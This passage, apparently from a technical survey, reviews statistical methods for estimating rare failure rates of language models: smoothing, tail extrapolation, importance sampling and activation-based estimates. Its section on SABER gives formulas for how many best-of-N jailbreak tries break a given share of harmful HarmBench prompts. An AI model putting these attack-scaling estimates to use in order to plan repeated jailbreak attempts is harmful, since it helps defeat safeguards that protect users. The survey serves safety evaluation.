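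In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question and added an instruction to act in one of eight roles, four of them medical. They expected only the non-medical roles to change the answers. GPT-4's answers changed significantly for the comedian and the conference reviewer, with divergences of 0.32 and 0.28, but not for the child, the robot from the future or any of the medical roles. The answers of Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, changed significantly for three of the medical roles and none of the others.

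The paper concludes that smaller models are less robust, but its results don't support this well. Llama-3.1-8B met the expectations better than GPT-4, with no significant shifts for medical roles and three for the others. Some of the 18 significant results in the full table are also probably false positives, since 72 tests at the 5% level would produce three or four by chance. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, which makes false positives rarer but requires more replies to detect a real effect.

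The test is best used as a preliminary step in measuring a margin. A significant shift may be harmless, as when a comedian gives the same correct advice with jokes. A rare failure hardly affects the distribution, and a small sample can miss it entirely. If a change causes failures in 1% of replies, a sample of 20 replies has an 82% chance of containing none. The test also depends on the embedding model, and it may miss a wrong drug dose if the two replies are otherwise worded alike.

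### Dividing a budget among prompts

Giving every prompt the same number of trials is simple but often wastes trials. How to divide them depends on whether the aim is to estimate an average or to find the prompts that can fail.

To estimate the average failure rate efficiently, each group of prompts should receive trials in proportion to its share of the prompts multiplied by its standard deviation per trial, √(P(1 − P)), where P is the group's failure rate. This is called Neyman allocation. Suppose 90% of prompts fail in 0.1% of trials and the other 10% fail in 10% of trials. Neyman allocation gives about half of all trials to the riskier group, and it needs only about a third as many trials as giving every prompt the same number would need for the same accuracy. The groups' failure rates must then be weighted by their shares of the prompts, since otherwise the risky prompts would count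 too much. The failure rates aren't known in advance, so a small pilot run has to supply rough values.

A sample large enough to estimate the average failure rate can still miss many of the prompts that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, drew five replies to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and then 150 new replies to each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of failing replies was nearly the same both times, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But only 771 prompts produced a failure in the small sample, about half as many as the 1,554 in the large one.

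Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in five replies, 790 had at least one failure in the next 150. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor to identify these prompts, using the results of the small sample, embeddings of the prompts and simple features of their text. It scored only prompts whose type of request was absent from its training data. The tenth of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of those that later failed, compared with 10% expected by chance. When the language model tested was Gemma 3n E4B, the figure was 18.7%.

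For Qwen, testing all the remaining prompts took about 935 replies per hidden failure found, and testing only the tenth that the trained model ranked highest would have taken about 370. A much simpler rule, ranking prompts by their similarity to the closest prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. It found hidden failures at 2.40 times the random rate, compared with 2.54 times for the trained model.

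About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low ranking is not evidence that a prompt is safe. One wrong verdict by the judge in 150 replies is enough to mark a prompt as failing. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand would mark 14% of prompts that never fail as hidden failures. In a check of 200 replies, the judge in this study agreed with a human on 80%, so some of the hidden failures may well be mistakes. A prompt with 150 clean replies could still have a failure probability of up to 2%.

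### Randomised smoothing

Random samples can also give a guaranteed distance, but only for a modified version of the model. This technique is called randomised smoothing, and its standard form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the input many times, runs the original model each time, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the triage assistant answers "urgent" with probability q under this noise, where q is above one half. Then the smoothed model answers "urgent" after any change to the input shorter than

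R = s·Φ⁻¹(q)

If an adversary shifts the input by a distance r, the centre of the noise moves with it, and some noisy points that used to give "urgent" now give "routine". For a given q, the shift lowers q the most when the acceptable region ends at a flat surface perpendicular to the shift. In that case q falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/s), which stays above one half as long as r is less than s·Φ⁻¹(q). So R is the distance given by the flat-boundary relation with P = 1 − q, but here it is guaranteed whatever the boundary's shape.

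In practice we don't know q, so we need a lower bound on it from samples. If all n samples give the same answer, the upper bound on the failure probability at 99.9% confidence is about 6.9/n, by the same calculation as the 3/n bound. This limits the radius that any given number of samples can certify:

| Noise samples, all with the same answer | Upper bound on P (99.9% confidence) | Certified radius |
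|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0069 | 2.5s |
| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 3.2s |
| 100,000 | 0.000069 | 3.8s |
| 1 million | 0.0000069 | 4.3s |
| 1 billion | 0.0000000069 | 5.7s |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.6s |

Doubling the radius from 3.8s to 7.6s takes about 5 billion times as many samples. Increasing s is the only practical way to get a larger radius, but then the model has to give correct answers under more noise. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical noise vector is 64s long, or 17 times the radius that 100,000 samples can certify. Models usually need training on noisy inputs to cope with this much noise.

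The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. The original model may still fail on an input very close to the prompt, or on the prompt itself, if the failures occupy too small a region to change the majority vote. A service that wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed model, which means running the original many times for each request.

For a language model, a radius in embedding space protects against a token substitution only if the two tokens' embeddings are closer together than the radius. Open-ended replies have no most common answer, so the vote has to be over the judge's verdicts. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to chat models by randomly changing characters in several copies of a prompt and following the majority verdict on the replies. Its guarantee is weaker than a certified radius, because it assumes that an adversarial prompt stops working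 once a certain number of its characters have changed.

### Extrapolating from small samples

With n trials, none of these methods can measure a failure probability much smaller than 1/n. To estimate smaller probabilities without running more trials, we have to assume something about the failures we haven't seen. The usual approach is to record a graded score for each trial, fit a curve to the scores, and read the failure probability from the part of the curve beyond the data. Wu and Hilton do something similar with activations.

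#### A normal curve for confidence scores

RoMA, the sampling method that Levy and colleagues compared with Exact Count, uses the confidence score of the model's second most likely answer. For the triage prompt, this is the probability of "routine". If only two answers are possible, the model fails when this probability exceeds 0.5.

RoMA draws up to about a thousand changes to a sentence and records the runner-up score for each. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies the Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them closer to normal, and checks again. The failure probability is the area under the fitted curve beyond the threshold.

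Suppose 1,000 changes to the triage prompt give runner-up scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations above the mean, so a fitted normal distribution gives a failure probability of Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Without assuming a distribution, the same 1,000 trials, with no failures, give an upper bound of 0.3%, so assuming normality lowers the figure by a factor of about 10,000.

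If the scores are normal, the estimate is quite precise. The uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation puts the failure probability between about one in 12 million and one in a million. The main risk is that the scores aren't normal far from the mean. Of 1,000 samples, only one or two typically lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a normality test on them shows almost nothing about the distribution five standard deviations above it.

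Levy and colleagues tested RoMA on two versions of the film-review classifier from their typo tests. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the scores passed as normally distributed for 81.60% of sentences with one version and 75.07% with the other. With typos, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. This is plausible because most typos hardly matter, but one in a decisive word may change the classification. Such a mixture of small and large effects doesn't form a single bell curve.

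The comparison with Exact Count and the full enumeration of typos both involved common failures, so they don't show how accurately the normal curve extrapolates to rare ones, where it would be most useful. In the Exact Count comparison, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values, but the networks that could be checked failed on 10.6% to 95.35% of inputs. At those rates, counting failures in a few thousand random samples would have been about as accurate. In the full enumeration, about 5% to 6% of typos caused failures.

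#### A Beta distribution across prompts

A determined user can keep retrying a request with random variations until one attempt succeeds. The relevant figure is then the share of prompts on which at least one of N tries succeeds. This is closely related to the compute margin, with tries in place of operations. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe SABER, a method that predicts this share for large N from fewer tries.

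The obvious way to predict what happens in N tries is to measure each prompt's success rate in a small sample and assume that rate holds. This goes wrong for prompts with no successes in the sample, because it treats their success rate as exactly zero. A prompt with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 tries.

SABER instead assumes that the success rates of different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a prompt with success rate θ, the chance that N tries all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of prompts that remain unbroken:

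U(N) = Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / ( Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N) ) ≈ C·N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant. The unbroken share therefore falls as a power of N. The most accurate version of SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each prompt and starts from the share measured after n tries:

U(N) = U(n)·(n/N)^α

For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α is 0.37, so making ten times as many tries multiplies the share of unbroken prompts by 10^(−0.37), or about 0.43. If 25% of prompts are unbroken after 100 tries, about 11% should be unbroken after 1,000.

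Feng and colleagues tested 159 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with three automated attacks, two models and two judges, for 12 combinations. They made 10,000 tries per prompt to establish the true values. From 100 tries per prompt, SABER predicted the success share at 1,000 tries with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious prediction. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors the paper lists average 1.66.) SABER's predictions were too low in nine combinations, which makes the models look safer than they are, and too high in two.

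The paper also tests whether the Beta distribution fits. Nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal, and two failed. However, the test results were a poor guide to prediction accuracy. The two that failed had errors of 0.50 and 2.29 points, while the marginal one had the largest error, 6.05 points.

When the number of tries is limited, spreading them over more prompts makes the estimate more accurate, but only up to a point. With about 800 tries in total, the mean error was 3.46 points for 20 tries on each of 40 prompts, 2.98 for ten tries on each of 80, and 3.42 for five tries on each of 159.

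The formula can also be inverted to find the number of tries needed to succeed on a share τ of the prompts:

N = n·( U(n) / (1 − τ) )^(1/α)

When α is small, the success share grows slowly and many tries are needed (the paper's comment on this formula states the reverse). Because the exponent contains 1/α, a small error in α greatly changes the predicted number of tries. If 25% of prompts are unbroken after 100 tries, reaching a 95% success share takes about 7,700 tries if α is 0.37, but 4,600 if it is 0.42 and 15,300 if it is 0.32. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues list, the predictions were within 20% of the true number of tries, but they extrapolated only from 200 tries to between 223 and 484.

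Under a Beta distribution, every prompt eventually breaks. The paper also describes a variant in which some share of prompts never breaks, so the curve levels off. In a small sample, a prompt that never breaks looks the same as one that breaks once in 100,000 tries, so the data provide little evidence about which version is right. In the example with α = 0.37, the standard version predicts that under 1% of prompts will survive a million tries. If 5% of prompts are unbreakable, the true figure is at least five times the prediction.

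#### The worst prompt among many

SABER predicts what happens with more tries on the same prompts. A developer about to release a model also needs to know what happens with more prompts, because a service with millions of users will receive some that are far riskier than any in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the highest failure probability grows with the number of prompts.

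Their method needs the failure probability p of each prompt, even when it is tiny. For a specified harmful output, a single forward pass is enough, because the probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute p for each of m test prompts, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share S of prompts that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
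3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to predict the highest score among n prompts, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard shapes as the sample grows. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume their scores are of this type. Later work on importance weighting uses the same theory.

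On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. If the line passes through 10⁻⁶ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000, that factor is 1.5, and the forecasts are 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. These forecasts are sensitive to the few points that define the line. If the value for 1,000 prompts were 10^(−4.4) instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.4%.

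Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested the method on Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A typical forecast is useful, but some are badly wrong, and the method gives no uncertainty estimate to show which.

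To test a definition of failure broader than one specified output, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability of the keyword appearing would exceed one half. Sampling replies takes far more computation than testing for a specified output, because 100 replies are too few to measure probabilities much below 1%.

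The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a failure probability of one in 100,000, that chance is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### When a fitted tail misleads

These extrapolations assume that failures are extreme cases of the variation already visible in the sample, so they can be badly wrong if the failures have a separate cause. Suppose the triage assistant is reliable except when a random change produces one particular abbreviation, which happens in one trial in 10,000. A thousand trials will miss it 90% of the time. The scores from those trials can look normal, and the fitted curve can give a failure probability of 3 in 10 million when the true probability is more than 300 times higher. No test of fit can detect this error from the sample. The assumption-free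 upper bound of 0.3% is still correct in this case, though it is far higher than the fitted estimate.

Fitting the curve to all the data is a common source of error, because most of the data come from ordinary cases, which then determine the curve's shape. Jones and colleagues compared their line through the top ten scores with a normal curve fitted to all the scores, using both to predict how many prompts would exceed a given failure probability when almost none in the test set did. The normal curve was wrong by an average of 3.31 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts and 4.04 with 1,000, a factor of about 11,000. The error of the line through the top ten fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude. More data didn't help the normal curve, presumably because they only fitted it more closely to the ordinary cases.

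Predicting held-out data is a better check than a test of fit. With 10,000 trials, one can fit the curve to 1,000 of them and see whether it predicts the most extreme scores in the rest. Repeating this with different subsets also shows how much the forecast depends on a few points. But success supports extrapolation only over a similar range. The published tests of SABER include predictions for 1,000 tries from 50, a factor of 20. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation from 100 prompts to as many as 500,000, a factor of 5,000. These tests don't show that either method works for a factor of a million.

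Extrapolation also requires the conditions to stay the same. SABER's α and β describe one set of prompts with one attack, one model and one judge, and changing any of these can change the result. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but users who want a failure will adapt their prompts to the model's responses.

If an extrapolated probability is well below 3/n, the difference comes from the shape of the curve, and more trials without failures do little to confirm the estimate. Checking it requires observing failures, and one way to get them with fewer trials is to sample from a distribution in which they are more common.

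## Importance weighting over inputs

Importance weighting draws inputs from a substitute distribution in which failures are more common, called the proposal distribution, and then corrects for the substitution.

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution, q(x) its probability under the proposal, and F(x) equal 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is a sum over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

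P = Σ p(x)·F(x) = Σ q(x)·w(x)·F(x), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. The sum on the right is the average of w(x)·F(x) over inputs drawn from q, so we can estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, running the model on each, and averaging:

P̂ = ( w(x₁)·F(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)·F(xₙ) ) / n

If q produces a failing input a thousand times too often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

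This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is P, as long as q can produce every failing input that p can produce. If q(x) is zero for some of those inputs, their terms are missing from the sum and the estimate is too low on average. Leaving out inputs that never cause a failure does not bias the estimate.

The relative error of the estimate is

e = √( (V − 1)/n )

where V is the average of w(x)²·F(x) under q, divided by P². If q is the same as p, all the weights are 1, V is 1/P, and this becomes the plain-sampling formula.

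### The ideal proposal

V can't be lower than 1, and it equals 1 for the proposal

q*(x) = p(x)·F(x) / P

which is the original distribution restricted to failing inputs. Every input drawn from q* fails and has weight P, so a single one would give the exact answer. But we can't sample from q* directly, because we don't know in advance which inputs fail. We couldn't compute the weights either, since they equal the number we are trying to measure. Practical methods therefore look for a distribution that resembles q* and has probabilities we can calculate.

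(This assumes that each input either always fails or never does. At temperatures above 0, an input may fail at some rate r(x) in between, and V is then lowest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√r(x).)

A proposal can fall well short of the ideal and still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose P is 10⁻⁶ and the model fails on half of the inputs drawn from q, with equal weights on all the failures. Each of those weights must be 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the average to equal P. V is then 2 and the relative error is 1/√n, so 100 samples give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs 10⁸ samples for the same error.

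### When the proposal misses failures

Now suppose the proposal covers only half of the failing region's probability under p and never samples the rest. Half of its samples still fail, but their weights are now 10⁻⁶, because the failures it covers have a total probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. With 100 samples, the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, with an apparent relative error of 10% and a 95% interval from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. The true value, 10⁻⁶, is well outside this interval. More samples only narrow the interval around the wrong value, and there is no sign in the data that half of the failing region is missing.

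Most proposals used in practice give the missed failures a tiny probability instead of zero. This makes the estimate unbiased, but it hardly helps. Suppose q produces an input from the other half of the failing region once in a million samples, and each such input has a weight of 0.5. A run of 100 samples then has a 99.99% chance of giving about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is half the true value, and otherwise gives about 0.005, which is 5,000 times too high. V is about 250,000, so reaching a 10% relative error takes 25 million samples, still a quarter of the number plain sampling needs.

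A poor proposal therefore usually makes a model look safer than it is.

### Effective sample size and defensive mixtures

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative:

m = (Σw)² / Σw²

For a failure probability, both sums should include only the failing samples, because the others contribute nothing to the estimate. The estimated relative error is then √(1/m − 1/n). If 50 of 100 samples fail with equal weights, m is 50 and the relative error is 10%, as before. If one of the 50 failures has 49 times the weight of each of the others, m drops to just under 4 and the relative error rises to about 50%.

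A low effective sample size shows that an estimate is unreliable, but an estimate can still be wrong when the effective sample size is high. In the example where the proposal never reaches half of the failing region, m is still 50.

Weights tend to be unequal when prompts are long. If tokens are independent, the weight of a prompt is the product of the weights of its tokens. Suppose a proposal changes the token probabilities at 30 positions that have no effect on whether the model fails, and the average squared weight at each is 1.26. V and the number of samples needed then both increase by a factor of 1.26³⁰, or about 1,000. A good proposal changes the original distribution only where this makes failures more likely.

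A defensive mixture limits the damage from a bad proposal. It draws a fixed share λ of samples from the original distribution p and the rest from the proposal q. The weights become p(x) / (λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)), which can't exceed 1/λ. The mixture can produce every failing input, and for a given relative error it never needs more than about 1/λ times as many samples as plain sampling. If q was already good, the mixture needs few extra samples. With λ = 0.1, the first example needs 122 samples instead of 100.

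However, a defensive mixture finds the failures that q misses only as fast as its draws from p do. In the example where q misses half of the failing region, a mixture with λ = 0.1 would draw one of the missed failures about once in 20 million samples, so the estimate from a run of 100 samples would still almost always be 5 × 10⁻⁷. The mixture is useful protection when failures are common enough for λn draws from p to include several.

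### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, formulated this estimation problem for language models and compared two importance-weighting methods with two methods that extrapolate from activations. They tested the methods on transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Failure again means that a chosen target token has the highest logit.

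The prompts come from eight distributions and are 21 to 34 tokens long:

- hexadecimal strings
- capitalised words from Python code
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- a sentence in which someone screams random capital letters
- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern of the form "A for …, R for …", which ends by asking for the word that goes with a random letter

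The random tokens are independent, so most prompts are gibberish, but their probabilities are known exactly and the weights are easy to compute.

Wu and Hilton estimated the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² samples, so the estimates at the low end have a relative error of nearly 50%. Each method was limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. In that many plain samples, even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

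#### Token gradients

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but makes those that favour the target more likely. It gives each token v at each position i a score sᵢ(v), which is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that choice of token. The score estimates how much the logit would rise if v were at position i. The proposal is

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v)·exp( sᵢ(v)/T )

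where T is a temperature that controls how far the proposal departs from p. Suppose the word "mild" has a 1% probability at some position in the triage prompt, and its score for the target "routine" is 2 points higher than that of any other word there, all of which have the same score. With T = 1, the proposal raises its probability to 7%. Prompts with "mild" have their weights multiplied by 0.14, and prompts with any other word have theirs multiplied by 1.06.

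The scores are averages over prompts from q, and q depends on the scores, so the method refines them together:

1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes q equal to p.
2. Draw 256 prompts from q, and compute the gradient of the target's logit for each.
3. Compute the importance-weighted estimate of P from these prompts.
4. Update the scores with the new gradients, using a running average in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the next.
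5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 256 batches, and average their estimates.

Each batch comes from a proposal that depends only on earlier batches, so every batch gives an unbiased estimate.

ITGIS adds up the separate effects of the tokens and ignores interactions between them. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token stands out, so there is little basis for making the proposal favor some tokens over others.

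#### A random walk through prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) uses the target's logit for the whole prompt, ℓ(x), so it can take account of interactions:

q(x) = p(x)·exp( ℓ(x)/T ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can't draw from this distribution directly, because that would require the logit for every possible prompt. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead takes a random walk from prompt to prompt, which in the long run visits each one in proportion to q(x):

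1. Start with a random prompt x from p.
2. Choose a random position, and compute the gradient of the target's logit there. Draw a replacement token from the same kind of distribution as in ITGIS, which gives a new prompt x′.
3. Compute the ratio ρ = q(x′)·φ(x|x′) / ( q(x)·φ(x′|x) ), where φ(x′|x) is the probability of suggesting x′ when the walk is at x. Z cancels out.
4. Move to x′ with probability ρ, or with certainty if ρ is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.
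5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Discard an initial stretch of the walk, and record the prompts after that.

The weight of a recorded prompt is Z·exp(−ℓ(x)/T). The same prompts also provide an estimate of Z, and substituting it gives

P̂ = Σ F(x)·exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Σ exp(−ℓ(x)/T)

where both sums run over the recorded prompts. (The paper's pseudocode has the weight upside down, but the text has it right.)

Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks of 3,072 steps and discarded the first 1,024 steps of each. The total of 98,304 steps is one and a half times the nominal budget. Successive prompts differ by at most one token, so the samples contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. A walk that reaches one kind of failing prompt may never reach another.

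Both methods need a suitable T. Wu and Hilton tried nine values on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and the best value ranged from 0.3 to 5, depending on the method, model and distribution. The budget does not include these tuning runs.

#### Extrapolating without a failure

The other two methods don't need to find any prompt that fails. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on random prompts. It fits a normal curve to the gaps and calculates the chance that the gap is zero, much as RoMA does with confidence scores.

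Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) creates new activations by recombining parts of observed ones:

1. Run the model on n random prompts, and record the final activation vector for each, from which a single matrix multiplication produces the logits.
2. Transform the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space for which the target token has the highest logit. Split each activation vector into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
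4. Combine every a with every b. The estimate is the share of the n² combinations in which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the values of a lets one count the failures without checking each combination. If a and b are independent and contribute equally to the failure, QLD needs about 1/√P samples, or 10,000 for P = 10⁻⁸. If the failure depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs about 1/P samples, as plain sampling does.

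Step 2 makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved at first, then levelled off and still performed worse than the importance-weighting methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points to outliers in the activations and finds that QLD mostly overestimates rare probabilities.

QLD and GLD have a practical advantage when there are many failures to check, because they can use the same 65,536 prompts for all 256 target tokens, while ITGIS and MHIS need a separate run for each token.

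#### Results

Wu and Hilton report the average squared error of the logarithm of each estimate, among other measures. Converted into factors, the typical errors were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| GLD | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both importance-weighting methods beat QLD at every size, and GLD was barely better than guessing. ITGIS was best on the 1-layer model but got worse as the models grew, and MHIS was clearly ahead on the 4-layer model. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being less linear and responding more to combinations of tokens. The "A for …" prompts fit this explanation, since the right answer depends on both the final letter and an earlier word. On those prompts with the 4-layer model, the typical error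 was a factor of 2.7 for MHIS and 8.5 for ITGIS. On Spanish words, ITGIS was better, with a factor of 6.4 against 9.0 for MHIS. Wu and Hilton's main loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily, gives the same overall ranking.

These errors are probably smaller than users of the methods would get. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many of the estimates were zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that nobody has the true probabilities in a real measurement. It also notes that searching over tokens often finds no failing prompt for the rarest targets, which is one reason it proposes a splitting method that works on activations instead.

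#### Failures that no search can find

Importance weighting performed best, but it must fail in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one particular string is computationally infeasible, so importance weighting would estimate that string's probability as zero. Treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

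This shows that estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. But the estimate relies on knowledge of how the function works, which neither QLD nor GLD uses, so the result doesn't show that they would get the right answer. Another reason Wu and Hilton pursue extrapolation is that training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate would be a new technique. Training it to lower an importance-weighted estimate amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which is already standard.

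They name two main limitations of the study. All the input distributions have independent tokens, which ITGIS requires and which makes MHIS simpler, and every failure is a single token at temperature 0. They suggest using a separate generative model to produce more realistic prompts and a judge model to define more complex failures. The gradient methods would then need a graded score from the judge in place of the target token's logit.

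### Learning where a model fails

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal without using gradients. It starts with a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*, as measured by the average of ln( q*(x)/q(x) ) under q*. If the family treats the parts of an input as independent, the closest member gives each value of each part the same frequency that it has among failing inputs. The method estimates those frequencies in rounds:

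1. Draw N inputs from the current proposal, which starts out equal to p, and keep those that fail.
2. For each value of each part, compute its share of the failures, counting each failure by its importance weight.
3. Move the proposal some of the way towards these shares, and repeat.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* to school maths problems whose names and numbers vary. They wrote nine templates with about 100,000 versions each and tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They drew K replies to each question and counted a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

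The failures were concentrated on particular input values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7, which was one of 31 possible values. In another problem, 86% of Qwen's failures involved a ratio with exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

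Even with this much concentration, the remaining failures limit how far importance weighting can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the fraction in the juggling problem were the only variable that mattered. A proposal that used 2/7 in 82% of questions, to match its share of the failures, would produce about 21 times as many failures as plain sampling. Yet it would need just as many samples for the same relative error, because the other 18% of failures would be rarer than under plain sampling and would have large weights. The best proposal would use 2/7 in only 28% of questions and would need a third as many samples as plain sampling.

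Moving only part of the way in step 3 therefore limits how much probability any value can lose, as well as improving stability. Kim and colleagues moved a tenth of the way in each of ten rounds, which leaves every value with at least 35% of its original probability, and then used a defensive mixture with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. For the juggling problem, they needed 2.4 to 5.4 times fewer samples than plain sampling, though the other variables also contributed to this reduction.

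The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with K = 16 and λ = 0.1. With the same λ and the largest K for each model, the median saving across 17 model-template combinations was 4.6-fold, and the lowest was 1.0-fold. With the smallest K, the median was about 2-fold. Majority voting filters out occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target, but it changes what counts as a failure. A service that shows users a single reply needs the failure probability for K = 1, where Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well.

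The savings estimates are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many values of N and reported the best trade-offs, while a user would have to choose N in advance. They simulated most trials by resampling stored replies. With about 100,000 versions per template, testing every version would take less computation than their largest runs, which use a million samples. The method makes more sense for templates with too many versions to list.

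The method produced precise comparisons. With 16 votes, the failure rates on one template were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, all of which would round to a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark. But the lowest rate measured overall was 0.017%, still above the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to. With eight votes, ten of the 27 combinations of model and template produced no failures, which leaves Step 1 nothing to learn from and allows only an upper bound on the failure rate. To work where plain sampling finds no failures, the method would need a graded score that shows which inputs come close to failing.

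### Estimates without sampling

The hash example suggests analysing how a model works instead of running it on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), also from the Alignment Research Center, does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of network that alternates matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function such as ReLU and has no attention. The networks have random weights and receive Gaussian inputs.

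The method, called cumulant propagation, tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian, such as skew. The version that stops at second order works like this:

1. Start with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the input.
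2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix W, replace μ with Wμ and Σ with WΣWᵀ.
3. At each ReLU layer, treat the input to every unit as Gaussian, and compute the mean and variance of its output exactly. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Multiply the covariance between two units by the probabilities that each of them is on.
4. Continue to the last layer, where the mean is the estimate.

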